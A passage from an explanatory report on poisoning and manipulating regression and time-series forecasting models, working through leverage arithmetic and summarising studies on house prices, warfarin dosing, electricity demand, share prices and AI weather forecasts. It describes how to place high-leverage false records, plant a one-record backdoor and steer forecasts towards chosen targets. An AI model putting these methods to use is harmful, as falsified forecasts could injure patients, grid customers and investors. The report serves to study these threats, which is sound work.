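| Plant with identical connected sensors | The maker; anyone who can exploit a shared flaw | Often after the process changes | Laboratory samples; instruments of another make |
| Model fitted by an outside firm | The client's staff; the outside firm | When the client orders it | Error on records the outside firm never saw |
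| Two Sigma's trading models, 2021–2023 | Researchers and other staff, later only certain engineers | Staff could change parameters between refits | Written requests that nobody reviewed in substance; colleagues who compared forecasts |

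## How far can a few false records move a fitted model?

One false record among thousands in the training data usually changes the fitted model very little, because the genuine records outweigh it. The false record's effect depends on how wrong its outcome is and how far its inputs lie from those of the genuine records.

### Six records and a straight line

Five true records lie exactly on the line y = 2x, at x = 1 to 5, so least squares gives a slope of 2 and an intercept of 0. The table shows the effect of adding one false record, either (5, 0) or (3, −4). Both have outcomes 10 below the true line.

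| | True records only | With (5, 0) added | With (3, −4) added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 2 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Intercept | 0 | 2.5 | −1.67 |
| Prediction at x = 1 | 2 | 3.25 | 0.33 |
| Prediction at x = 3 | 6 | 4.75 | 4.33 |
| Prediction at x = 5 | 10 | 6.25 | 8.33 |
| MSE on the true records | 0 | 4.69 | 2.78 |

The false record at x = 3 lowers the whole line by 1.67 but doesn't change the slope, because 3 is the average of the inputs. The one at x = 5 tilts the line, so the model overestimates at x = 1 and underestimates badly at x = 5. Although the two records are equally wrong, the one at x = 5 increases the MSE nearly 70% more.

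The difference is due to leverage. When someone adds a record, the line moves part of the way towards it, and leverage is the fraction of the gap that the line closes. At x = 5 the line fell by 3.75 towards an outcome 10 below it, so the leverage is 0.375. At x = 3 it fell by 1.67, so the leverage is 0.167. Leverage depends only on the inputs. A false record at (20, 0), far outside the genuine data, would have a leverage of 0.97. The new line would pass almost through it, with a slope of −0.26.

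High leverage also helps to hide a false record. The record (5, 0) did more harm than (3, −4), but after the refit it lies closer to the new line, at a distance of 6.25 compared with 8.33. This is a problem for trimmed regression, which discards the records with the largest residuals.

For least squares with any number of inputs, one extra record has exactly this effect:

change in parameters = A⁻¹x(y − xᵀθ) / (1 + xᵀA⁻¹x)

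Here θ lists the constant and the weights of the clean fit. The false record has inputs x, with a 1 in front for the constant, and outcome y, so y − xᵀθ is its distance from the clean prediction. X is the table of genuine inputs, with one row per record, and A = XᵀX measures the number of genuine records and their spread in each direction. The inverse A⁻¹ is largest in the directions where the genuine data vary least, and a false record has the most influence there.

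For the record (5, 0), the distance is −10, A⁻¹x is (−0.4, 0.2) and xᵀA⁻¹x is 0.6. The coefficients therefore change by (−0.4, 0.2) × (−10) / 1.6 = (2.5, −1.25), which moves the intercept from 0 to 2.5 and the slope from 2 to 0.75. For (3, −4), A⁻¹x is (0.2, 0). Because the second entry is zero, no false outcome at x = 3 can change the slope, however extreme it is. The leverage is xᵀA⁻¹x / (1 + xᵀA⁻¹x), which is 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.375 for the record at x = 5.

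### The effect of the poisoning rate

If the training data held 200 copies of each true record, or 1,000 records in all, adding one false record (5, 0) would lower the slope by only 0.01. An attacker would have to add many false records to match the effect in the first table. The next table shows the result when copies of (5, 0) make up a given share of the training data. The typical error is the square root of the MSE.

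| Poisoning rate | Slope | Prediction at x = 5 | Typical error | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 1.81 | 9.42 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4% | 1.63 | 8.89 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| 10% | 1.17 | 7.50 | 1.44 | 2.08 |
| 20% | 0.57 | 5.71 | 2.47 | 6.12 |

Raising the share of false records from 2% to 4% nearly doubles the typical error but almost quadruples the mean squared error (MSE). Papers on poisoning mostly report MSE, so the increases they report look larger than the increase in error a user of the model would notice.

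Each additional false record also moves the fitted line less than the one before. The prediction at x = 5 cannot fall below 0, however many copies of (5, 0) the attacker adds, because a line that predicts 0 there already passes through the false records.

### Two nested problems

An attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible has to predict what the owner will do. The owner fits the model to all the records, without knowing that some are false. The attacker chooses false records that will make the resulting model as inaccurate as possible on genuine data. One problem sits inside the other:

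- attacker: choose the false records that maximise the error of θ* on genuine records
- owner: θ* = the parameters that minimise the error on genuine and false records together

Mathematicians call this bilevel optimisation. With one false record and one input, it is easy to solve. Suppose the attacker must keep x between 1 and 5 and y between 0 and 10. The damage grows with the false record's distance from the true line and its leverage, and both are greatest at (5, 0). The opposite corner, (1, 10), has the same leverage but is only 8 from the line, so it gives an MSE of 3.0 instead of 4.69.

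Finding the most damaging set of false records becomes very hard when there are hundreds of them, because the best position for each one depends on all the others. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time. Researchers instead start from altered copies of genuine records and adjust them step by step until the damage stops growing. This may not find the worst set, so even an attack described as optimal in a paper may do less damage than a perfectly informed attacker could.

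### Loans and houses

In 2018, Jagielski and colleagues applied this approach to three public datasets in the study that most later work on poisoning regression builds on. Their models predicted the interest rates of loans made through the American platform Lending Club, the sale prices of 1,460 houses, and the warfarin doses of 5,700 patients. To make the datasets comparable, the researchers used 1,400 records from each and trained on a third of them. They tested poisoning rates from 4% to 20%, adding roughly 19 to 117 false records to about 467 genuine ones.

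They scaled every outcome so that the lowest value in the data is 0 and the highest is 1. The square root of the MSE is therefore the typical error as a share of that range. The table gives results for LASSO at a 20% rate, including those from Wen and colleagues, who reran the attack two years later and also tried one of their own.

| Data | Attack | MSE | Typical error, as a share of the range |
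|---|---|---|---|
| Houses | Adapted from classification, 2018 | 0.054 | 23% |
| Houses | Best attack by Jagielski and colleagues | 0.369 | 61% |
| Houses | Same method, rerun by Wen and colleagues | 0.085 | 29% |
| Houses | Wen and colleagues' own attack | 0.10 | 32% |
| Loans | Adapted from classification, 2018 | 0.027 | 16% |
| Loans | Best attack by Jagielski and colleagues | 0.0376 | 19% |
| Loans | Same method, rerun by Wen and colleagues | 0.062 | 25% |
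| Loans | Wen and colleagues' own attack | 0.094 | 31% |

A model with an error of 61% of the range is less accurate than guessing the midpoint every time. If the house prices ran from £50,000 to £750,000, the model would typically be wrong by about £425,000, whereas someone who valued every house at £400,000 could never be wrong by more than £350,000. A lender would notice this the first time it compared the model's valuations with real sale prices.

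The 0.369 also looks fragile. Jagielski and colleagues report the same figure at 12%, 16% and 20%, so adding false records beyond 12% did not increase the error. When Wen and colleagues reran the method at 20%, they got less than a quarter of that MSE on the house data, but a higher MSE than the original study on the loan data. Both teams averaged five runs. They probably got different results because they used different records and attack settings.

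Wen and colleagues' attack did more damage than the 2018 method in all 16 combinations of dataset and linear model they tested. The largest difference was on a fourth dataset, about bicycle hire, where the MSE was about four times as high. The two attacks maximise slightly different quantities, the older one the model's error on genuine records, whereas the newer one maximises the scatter of the entire training set, including the false records.

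Jagielski and colleagues suggest that the loan data was harder to poison than the house data because loan rates don't follow a straight line closely. When genuine records lie close to the line, a false one can be much further from it than any of them, but the genuine loan records were widely scattered. The clean model also had a high MSE, so some of the 19% error on the loan data was there before the attack.

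The house data also had 275 inputs for only about 467 training records, after the researchers had turned each category, such as the type of roof, into yes-or-no columns. In least squares without a penalty, the records' leverages add up to the number of parameters, so the average leverage here would be about 0.6. LASSO's penalty reduces it. A lender with 100,000 loans and 89 inputs would have an average leverage below 0.001, and each false loan would affect the fitted model far less.

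### Warfarin doses

The table shows how much the attack by Jagielski and colleagues changed predicted warfarin doses at a 20% poisoning rate.

| Quantile | Weekly dose before the attack (mg) | Change, ridge regression | Change, LASSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.5 | 32% | 37% |
| 0.25 | 21 | 88% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 151% | 139% |
| 0.75 | 41.5 | 274% | 224% |
| 0.9 | 52.5 | 460% | 359% |

These changes are quantiles, although the paper's text describes some of them as averages. The 0.25 row means that with LASSO a quarter of patients had their dose changed by 93% or less. Half had a change of at least 139%, and a tenth had a change of at least 359%. Each column is ranked separately, so the patient with the median dose is not necessarily the one with the median change.

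A dose can't fall by more than 100%, so a change of 139% means either a large overdose or a negative prediction that no doctor would follow. An increase of that size would raise a weekly dose of 30 mg to about 72 mg. At a rate of 8%, half of the patients' doses still changed by about 75% or more.

Müller and colleagues tested a far lower share of false records on the same drug: 2%, which one average contributor could supply. Across seven types of model, the median error rose from 8.5 to 11.1 mg a week. Doctors can tolerate some error, so the researchers also counted the patients whose predicted dose was within 20% of the right one. That number fell by a median of 21%. The harm is still serious, and this experiment is a better guide to what one dishonest contributor could do than the one with 20% false records.

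The fitting method made a large difference. Huber regression, which gives large residuals less influence than least squares does, had an error of 8.40 mg before the attack and 8.46 mg after it, even though it was designed to handle accidental errors in data. Jagielski and colleagues found it much less effective against their own attack, which kept false records closer to the genuine ones.

### Neural networks

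A straight line fitted to true and false records ends up between them, but a neural network can curve to fit both. If the false records lie where there are no true ones, the network can fit them without changing its predictions anywhere else. Müller and colleagues saw this with the simpler of Jagielski and colleagues' two attacks, which pushes false values to the ends of their ranges. At a 10% poisoning rate, a network's MSE rose only from 0.051 to 0.055.

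To harm a flexible model, false records have to contradict genuine ones with similar inputs. Müller and colleagues designed such an attack and tested it on 26 datasets. False records at a rate of 4% doubled the MSE of most models, including neural networks. The clean MSE was typically about 0.003, so the typical error rose from about 5.5% of the outcome's range to 7.7%. On the warfarin data, 2% false records reduced the neural network's number of acceptable doses by 11%, about half the reduction for most linear models. But the network was less accurate to begin with, and its error after the attack, 12.3 mg a week, was larger than theirs.

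Carnerero-Cano and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to compute optimal indiscriminate attacks on neural networks that do regression. They trained small networks with two hidden layers on Lending Club loans and heart disease data, with up to 45% false records. The methods they tried for removing false records generally worked less well for the networks than for linear models. This matters because lenders and property websites are replacing linear models with more flexible ones.

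A theoretical result describes how the damage grows. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studied kernel regression, which makes each prediction from the most similar training records and which mathematicians use as a model of very wide neural networks. Suppose an attacker adds m nearly identical false records close to one chosen input. Under simplifying assumptions, the prediction there shifts by an amount proportional to

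m / (c + k·m)

where c grows with the size of the dataset and the strength of the penalty, and k measures how similar the false records are to each other. While m is small, each false record adds about the same amount. Once k·m is much larger than c, more records make almost no difference, just as with the copies of (5, 0). Granziol's experiments used images, so nobody should read a percentage for loans or electricity demand from them.

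Some neural networks are hard to poison. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) examined networks that learn the normal behaviour of an industrial plant and raise an alarm when readings depart from it. Owners retrain such networks periodically, which gives an attacker repeated chances to add false data, yet the study found them robust. Its title refers to corrupting a system so gradually that nobody notices.

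### Changing one forecast and leaving the rest alone

Most of these attacks are indiscriminate. A straight line with a single input limits how precisely an attacker can target predictions. In the six-record example, any change to the line alters at least four of the five predictions at x = 1 to 5, because two different straight lines can cross only once. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues note that targeted attacks on linear regression also affect predictions the attacker did not choose.

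Extra inputs make it easier for an attacker to change some forecasts without changing others. Suppose an electricity demand model is fitted to 1,000 days, ten of them public holidays, and its only input is whether the day is a holiday. Its holiday forecast is the average demand on past holidays. If an attacker adds two false holiday records, each 500 MW below that average, the holiday forecast falls by 83 MW (1,000 MW divided by 12 records) and the forecast for ordinary days doesn't change.

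The poisoning rate in this example is 0.2%. If the model's typical error is 150 MW, its MSE over the genuine days rises from 22,500 to about 22,570, or 0.3%, which is too small a change to notice. Checking the holidays separately would help only a little, because chance typically moves the average error over ten days by 47 MW. A real demand model also uses temperature, time of day and often recent demand. If it uses recent demand, a false reading can also affect later forecasts.

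Researchers have tested false records on real demand data, mostly to raise overall error. In *Poisoning Attack on Load Forecasting*, Liang, He and Chen (2019) used data from an international forecasting competition. According to *Data Poisoning* (2024), a review of threats to power grids, they falsified past demand, past temperatures, or both. Each approach misled the forecasts even with false-data detectors in place. The temperature result matters because a weather archive may be easier for an attacker to reach than a grid operator's meter records.

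The review also discusses forecasting models that many customers train together without sharing their meter data. Each customer sends updated weights, so one dishonest participant has less influence on the shared model, but there are more participants whom an attacker could compromise.

*Bi-Level Poisoning Attack Model and Countermeasure for Appliance Consumption Data* (2021) reports that a 10% poisoning rate changed a linear model's predictions of household appliance energy use by up to 287%. A large percentage change can still be a small amount of energy. An increase of 287% would raise a prediction of 50 watt-hours to about 194, which is less than an electric oven uses in a few minutes. Researchers have also studied targeted poisoning of linear models that forecast demand for goods. In these attacks, the attacker changes one chosen forecast, such as next month's orders for a single product,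 without spoiling the model's overall accuracy.

An attacker may also want to change a weight instead of a prediction, such as a weight that an insurer or assessor uses to justify a charge. *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression* (Li, Lai and Cui, 2021) derives an exact formula for the single false record that changes one chosen weight the most, given a limit on the record's size. It also covers the harder problem of changing one weight while disturbing the others as little as possible.

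In an extreme case, one false record can determine the weight a model gives to an input, however large the dataset is. Suppose a valuation model has a yes-or-no input for a private helipad, and none of the 100,000 genuine houses has one. An attacker adds a single false sale of a house with a helipad, at £300,000 above the price predicted from the other inputs. Least squares then gives the helipad a weight of £300,000 and fits the false sale perfectly, so its leverage is 1 and its residual is 0. Valuations of houses without a declared helipad don't change, but an owner who falsely declares one raises their house's valuation by £300,000.

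Security researchers call this kind of hidden response a backdoor. It combines poisoning with input manipulation, since the attacker first plants the response and later supplies the input that triggers it. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that one false record can be enough to plant a backdoor in linear regression and in a common type of neural network. The trigger is a pattern spread across many inputs, which is harder to spot than a helipad. The attacker can also adjust the strength of the pattern to choose the number the model predicts.

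### Do real attackers have this much data?

Critics of these experiments mainly object that real attackers rarely control so much of the training data and don't compute optimal false records. The first objection is strong for datasets with many unconnected contributors. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed people who work with AI and compared their answers with the assumptions in research papers. Most poisoning papers altered 10–30% of the training data, which didn't match the access practitioners said outsiders had.

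The same percentage can also mean very different numbers of false records. In Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, a rate of 4% meant about 19 false houses. For a model fitted to 400,000 sales, it would mean nearly 16,700 false sales, each needing a plausible address, price and date. A ring of sellers might fake twenty sales in one street, but it couldn't realistically fake thousands across a county.

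However, practitioners may underestimate how exposed their data are. In the same survey, some who said outsiders couldn't access their training data also said that much of it came from public sources. The public share was between half and three-quarters for 7.4% of them, and higher for another 10%. An attacker can falsify a public source before a company copies it, without breaking into the company's database.

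Sensors are the other exception. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that identical devices can share flaws, which makes a rate of 20% or even 45% believable, though they cite no real case. The paper mills did reach 100%, but with only five days of data from a single customer.

### Do real attackers need optimal records?

The objection about computing false records comes mainly from research on network intrusion. An attacker improves a false record step by step by calculating gradients, which show how a small change in each value would affect the damage. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) quotes the statement "Real attackers don't compute gradients" from the security researcher Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, who had been unable to find an attacker who did. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial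 Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also states that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, and adds that the most practical attacks are simple changes that require no knowledge of the model.

Both papers are about input manipulation against classifiers, but the Colorado farmers and the paper mills didn't need gradients either.

Crude false records can work nearly as well as optimal ones, so this objection offers a model's owner limited reassurance. Jagielski and colleagues' simpler attack uses only the model's outputs when queried and the averages and correlations of the genuine data. On the house data it took about a tenth of a second, compared with 337 to 408 seconds for the optimised attack. It was usually less damaging, but it matched the optimised attack with ridge regression on two of the datasets and beat it by 11% with LASSO on the loan data. Müller and colleagues'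 attack needs neither gradients nor access to the model.

An attacker doesn't need the owner's exact training data. Jagielski and colleagues designed false records on a substitute dataset and then added them to the real one. On the warfarin and loan data, optimised records designed this way did 3% to 30% more damage than those designed on the real training data. On the housing data, they did 78% more damage to LASSO but 52% less to ridge regression. Knowing less can't help an attacker, so the increases must be due to chance or to searches that didn't find the most damaging records.

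These tests favored the attacker by supplying good substitute data. Jagielski and colleagues used data that closely resembled the owner's, and Müller and colleagues drew theirs at random from the same dataset as the training records. A fraudster with sale prices from another town, or from three years ago, would have a worse substitute. Neither study shows how quickly the damage falls as the substitute data becomes less like the owner's.

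Some attackers would choose an easier method than poisoning. *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019) observes that grid operators often secure the fitted model but have to use weather forecasts from outside. Its attacks therefore falsify the temperatures that go into each demand forecast rather than the model. For an attacker who wants to distort tomorrow's forecast, this is also quicker than falsifying old records and waiting for the operator to refit the model.

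Surveys offer some evidence of what happens in practice. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) described poisoning and other threats to practitioners and asked how relevant each was to their work. The reasons they gave included having encountered the threat, thinking it easy to carry out, and thinking another threat more likely. Such answers can show that attacks on machine learning are a practical concern, but they give no poisoning rate or financial loss, and they don't separate regression models from classifiers. A company that has never found a false record may have had none or may not have looked for them.

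## How does one false reading spread through a time-series forecast?

A time series is a list of readings in time order, such as hourly demand or daily share prices. Models that forecast a time series use the latest readings as inputs, so a false reading changes the next forecast. This makes them more exposed than a house valuation model, which a false sale doesn't affect until someone refits the model.

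The simplest of them is the autoregressive model, which predicts the next value from a weighted sum of the last d values:

x(t+1) = a + w₁·x(t) + w₂·x(t−1) + … + w_d·x(t−d+1)

Analysts can fit the weights by least squares, as with the house prices. The formula predicts only one step ahead. To predict further, they can feed each prediction back in as if it were a reading, a method called recursive forecasting.

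Suppose x(t) is the number of megawatts by which electricity demand exceeds its normal level in hour t, and the model is x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t). If someone adds 10 to the last reading, the next three forecasts are too high by 9, 8.1 and 7.3, and the errors over all later hours add up to 90. If the weight were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the first three errors would be 5, 2.5 and 1.25, and the total would be only 10. A false reading therefore spreads furthest in a series that changes slowly, where the last value is a good guide to the next.

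This error soon passes. An hour later a genuine reading arrives, and the next set of forecasts starts from that. (If the model uses the last 24 readings, the false one stays among its inputs for 24 hours.) The damage lasts longer if the false reading stays in the archive and the owner refits the model to it. For this model, least squares gives

w = sum of x(t)·x(t+1) ÷ sum of x(t)²

The genuine history in this example gives a weight of 2,250 ÷ 2,500 = 0.9. Someone then changes one old reading from 0 to 10. The readings on either side are also 0, so the numerator stays the same, but the denominator grows by 100 and the weight falls to 0.865. The table compares the two kinds of falsification when the true latest reading is 20.

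| Hours ahead | Honest forecast | Latest reading falsified by +10 | Old reading falsified by +10, model refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0 | 27.0 | 17.3 |
| 2 | 16.2 | 24.3 | 15.0 |
| 3 | 14.6 | 21.9 | 13.0 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 10.5 | 4.7 |

The false input causes larger errors here, but the altered weight affects every forecast until someone corrects the archive and refits the model. The altered weight also shifts forecasts in the opposite direction, because an isolated high reading in the archive makes high demand look short-lived. The refitted model therefore predicts too little whenever demand is above normal. Five such readings would cut the weight to 0.75.

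### Steering a forecast towards a target

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2016) shows how someone could steer a time-series forecast to a chosen result. In it, Bob forecasts with an autoregressive model whose weights are fixed. Alice, who stands to gain from his forecasts, can alter the past values he feeds into the model. Despite the paper's title, this is input manipulation rather than data poisoning, because the weights never change.

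Alice has a target series, meaning the forecasts she would like Bob to make for each of the coming days. She chooses the changes to the past values that minimise

distance between Bob's forecasts and her target + cost of making the changes

while keeping the changes within a set limit. In the paper's example, Bob predicts Wednesday to Friday from Monday and Tuesday, with a weight of 0.5 on the latest day and −0.6 on the day before. The first row below is from the paper, and the others follow from the same weights.

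| Values given to Bob | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 1, Tuesday 2 (honest) | 0.4 | −1 | −0.74 |
| Monday 1, Tuesday 3 | 0.9 | −1.35 | −1.22 |
| Monday 2, Tuesday 1 | −0.7 | −0.95 | −0.06 |

Raising Tuesday's value raises Wednesday's forecast but lowers the other two, because of the negative weight. If Alice wants a higher forecast for Friday and can change each value by at most 1, she should raise Monday's value and lower Tuesday's.

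Alice can't produce every set of forecasts. For example, she can't get 1, 10 and 10 for Wednesday, Thursday and Friday, because once Wednesday is 1 and Thursday is 10, the formula gives 4.4 for Friday. Even to get the 1 and the 10, she would have to report about −15 for Monday and −16 for Tuesday, which Bob would surely question.

She can also find the model's weights without stealing it, if she knows that it uses two past values and sees Tuesday's value and Bob's three forecasts. These give her two equations, which she can solve for the two weights.

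How much an attacker can change the data depends on who she is. A hacker who fakes visits to a website can add only a limited number a day and can't remove genuine ones. A paper mill can raise or lower its electricity use, but it has to pay for the extra power or lose production. The mill example is hypothetical, though it is close to what the two mills in Maine did.

The paper's main motivation comes from futures markets, where two traders agree today on a price for, say, natural gas next week. When the day comes, one pays the other the difference between the agreed price and the market price. If they agree on $4.00 a unit for 10,000 units and the market price is $3.80, the buyer loses $2,000. A seller who expects $3.80 therefore gains by making the buyer's model predict $4.10, for instance by misreporting how much gas is in storage.

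Alfeld and his co-authors tested this on US natural gas prices from 2014, with a model that used five past days to forecast ten. One attacker wanted peaks of 0.15 above the average price on the fifth and tenth days, and another wanted equally deep dips. Both could only raise past prices, and by at most 0.1 in total. The attacker who wanted peaks came very close to the best result the model allowed. The one who wanted dips was much more successful on the tenth day than on the fifth, because the limits on changing prices ruled out a better attack.

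Nobody traded on these forecasts, so the experiment measures control over a forecast but not profit. Alice also has an unusual advantage, because she sees all the past values before she changes any. Someone falsifying accounts after the event would have the same advantage, but someone tampering with a live sensor has to commit to each false reading without knowing the next genuine one.

### Share prices

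Newer experiments use neural networks. In *Targeted Manipulation*, Luszczynski (2025) trained one called N-HiTS to predict the next 20 days of share prices from the last 100, using up to ten years of daily prices for 360 S&P 500 companies. Luszczynski then altered the price histories of 72 other companies, changing each day's price by at most 2% of that share's median price. The table gives averages over those 72 companies.

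| Aim of the manipulation | Average error ($) | Slope from first to last forecast ($ a day) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.15 | 0.034 |
| Largest possible error | 3.38 | 0.035 |
| Steeper rise from first day to last | 2.26 | 0.068 |
| Steeper trend throughout | 2.49 | 0.054 |

The manipulation designed to cause the largest error raised it by 57% but hardly changed the slope, so it would not have made any share look like a better purchase. The manipulation targeting the first and last days doubled the slope but raised the average error by only 5%, so an owner who monitored the average error would probably have missed it. A neural network trained to recognise these altered prices was right 52% of the time, about as good as guessing.

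Luszczynski had full access to the model and could rewrite the whole price history. The experiment didn't simulate any trades, so it can't show what the steeper forecasts would have cost an investor.

An earlier study, *Investigating machine learning attacks on financial time series models* (Gallagher, Pitropakis and colleagues, 2022), did simulate trading, but with a classifier rather than a regression model. The classifier used 30 days of Google's share price to choose whether to buy or sell for the following fortnight. Changing one of the 30 prices by about $10 reduced simulated profits roughly half as much as changing all 30 by about $4.50.

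They also poisoned the training data by swapping the labels on 10% of the examples, choosing those that had done worst in simulated trading. A simulated profit of $2,748 became a loss of $915, but the share of correct decisions fell only slightly. That share counts every decision equally, although a few trades accounted for much of the money.

### Electricity demand and wind power

Demand models use weather forecasts as well as past demand, and researchers have mostly attacked them through the weather inputs. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019) tested three demand models with false temperatures that differed from the true ones by at most 1 °F in some runs and up to 5 °F in others. All three models became less accurate as these differences grew. Attempts to lower the forecast generally worked better than attempts to raise it, and a forecast that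 is too low usually costs grid operators more than one that is too high.

In *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, temperature changes of only a few degrees moved demand forecasts far from their original, accurate values. The attacker doesn't know the model's weights but can query it, and finds the most useful temperatures to falsify by altering each one slightly and watching the forecast. When the researchers used the false forecasts to schedule power stations on a small simulated grid, operators often had to cut off customers' power.

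A power grid is least able to tolerate a wrong demand forecast while it is recovering from a blackout. Operators reconnect one district at a time, and demand in each is at first well above normal because heaters and refrigerators all start together. In *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025) simulated a local network that used demand forecasts to plan these reconnections. Falsifying a few selected weather inputs made some of the reconnections impossible, because local generators and batteries couldn't match the real demand or change their output fast enough.

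Wind power forecasts are vulnerable in much the same way. In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) review several experiments on such forecasts. One found that wind forecasts are easiest to distort when the wind is strong. A likely reason is that a turbine's output rises with the cube of the wind speed until the output reaches its maximum, so an error of 1 m/s changes the predicted output over three times as much at 10 m/s as at 5 m/s. Another experiment, on wind and solar power together, found that false forecasts led to high costs and possible instability in the grid.

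### When a larger error costs less

Kortmann and Cramer simulated how a false forecast affects a factory's electricity bill. The factory saves money by running harder in the hours when it expects electricity to be cheap. A neural network predicted German electricity prices for each hour of the next day from the previous day's prices and forecasts of demand, wind and solar output. The researchers falsified these inputs, either to make the forecast error as large as possible or to invert the day's predicted prices so that expensive hours looked cheap.

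The attack that aimed for the largest error produced errors two to three times as big, but it cost the factory much less. An example with invented prices shows why. A factory can run at 3 a.m., when power will cost €60 per megawatt-hour, or at noon, when it will cost €70. If the forecast is €30 too low for both hours, the factory still runs at 3 a.m. and loses nothing. If the forecast swaps the two prices, it is wrong by only €10 in each hour, but the factory runs at noon and pays €10 more per megawatt-hour.

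Kortmann and Cramer judged that a person could overlook changes of up to about a tenth of each input's standard deviation. Within that limit, the factory kept about 90% of its savings. Without an attack, a factory with 50% spare capacity saved 8.3% of its bill by running flexibly, so the loss was around 0.8% of the bill. With changes five times as large, the upside-down forecasts wiped out the savings, but the changes left obvious jumps in the data.

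These are the most useful results here for judging financial harm, and they are fairly reassuring. They cover one month of prices and an attacker who knew the forecasting model completely. But the attacker didn't calculate which false prices would cost this factory the most, so a better-informed attacker might do more damage.

### AI weather forecasts

AI weather models often forecast recursively too. Google DeepMind's GenCast uses the two latest states of the atmosphere to predict the state 12 hours later, then uses that prediction as an input for the next step. In the demand example, the error shrank at each step because the weight was below 1. With a weight of 1.5, an error of 10 would grow to 15, 22.5 and 33.8 over the next three steps. Some disturbances in the atmosphere grow like this, which makes weather models attractive to attackers.

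Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, searched for the small changes to GenCast's starting data that would distort its forecasts most. They picked 100 large population centres around the world, assigned each a random date in 2022, and altered the data from two days before that date. They limited the added noise in each variable to 0.25% of its usual error, which they considered less than a single satellite contributes. At that limit, they could raise the forecast for the chosen place by 24.6 °C, 221 mm of rain in 12 hours, or 31 m/s of wind, which is enough for a hurricane.

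They could also hide real events. In rerun forecasts of past weather, they removed the rain that Cyclone Amphan brought to land in 2020 and moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted landfall away from New Orleans. Their attempt to hide the European heatwave of 2006 was less convincing because the forecast showed temperatures of 5–10 °C around the North Sea during a record-breaking summer.

Ordinary measurement errors don't have such effects. The developers of another model, FourCastNet, found that random noise in the starting data barely changed its average forecast. *Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that designed changes to that data could make the model's forecast for 24 hours ahead look more like a chosen false target than like the real weather.

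Changes designed to shift a forecast all push it in the same direction, while random changes mostly cancel out. In a linear model with 5 million equally weighted inputs, about as many as in one GenCast weather state, designed changes would move the prediction about 2,200 times as far as random changes of the same size typically do.

Arif and colleagues concede that a meteorologist could easily spot their crudest attack, which altered every variable everywhere. They could still change the forecast substantially by altering only temperature, or only temperature over South America.

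Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025), in *FABLE*, suggest a financial motive for attacking a weather forecast. A false forecast of heavy rain in Iowa might lead farmers to delay planting, and someone who had already bet on crop prices could profit. Such an attacker would want to change the forecast for Iowa without changing it elsewhere. Older methods caused visible changes far from the target and made neighbouring places less similar than they naturally are. To avoid this, *FABLE* separates the weather data into broad patterns and fine detail, and makes most of its changes in the detail.

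They also cite an experiment on false historical data, which alters a model's weights during training. Several participants trained a temperature model together, and false data from a few of them distorted its predictions over large regions. The experiments on GenCast and FourCastNet measured changes in forecasts but did not estimate what a false forecast would cost.

### Large pretrained models

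Since about 2023, developers have released large models that are trained on time series from many fields and can forecast a new series without further training. A utility could give such a model its last 128 hourly readings and receive a forecast. A false reading can't alter the model's weights, because nobody refits the model to the utility's data, and the reading drops out of the inputs after 128 hours. But anyone can download many of these models, so an attacker can test false readings on an exact copy.

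In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested six time-series foundation models on eight datasets. The table gives the forecast error after manipulation as a multiple of the error before it, for electricity use and solar power. The researchers could not apply their main copy-based method to Chronos and TabPFN-TS, which convert readings into discrete steps.

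| Model | Electricity, attacker has a copy | Electricity, attacker can only query | Solar, attacker has a copy | Solar, attacker can only query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 28 | 2.5 | 50 | 4.0 |
| TimeMoE | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| UniTS | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Moirai | 1.3 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Chronos | – | 1.1 | – | 1.6 |
| TabPFN-TS | – | 1.5 | – | 2.6 |

The fiftyfold error was measured in one model and is a poor guide to the others. It is also an average over attacks of different strengths. These attacks altered between a quarter and all of the past readings, with the maximum change ranging from 0.25 to 1 times the variance of the series, and many of the changes were conspicuous.

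TimeMoE's low figures may understate how much damage an attack can do. An attacker with a copy of the model knows more than one who can only send queries, so should do at least as much damage, but against TimeMoE the attacker with a copy did less. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model's design interferes with the method they used to calculate the changes, so a better method might well do more damage.

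As in the simple autoregressive model, the latest readings were the most vulnerable. Giving the models a longer history made their forecasts from unaltered data more accurate, but it also gave the attacker more readings to falsify. When the attacker could change half of the readings, extending the history from 128 to 512 readings increased the error more than sevenfold. Changing the whole trend of a forecast was easier than changing one short stretch, so it would be easier to make a share look promising than to falsify forecast demand for a single hour.

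### What limits these attacks in practice

The researchers in these experiments could change the data at will, but an outsider would first need a way to insert false values. This is hard with share prices because they are public. A fund could find errors of up to 2% in its price history by comparing it with another supplier's. The manipulation would work only on someone who relied on a single feed, or whose computers the attacker had broken into. The gas storage figures in the futures example are easier to falsify because fewer people can check them.

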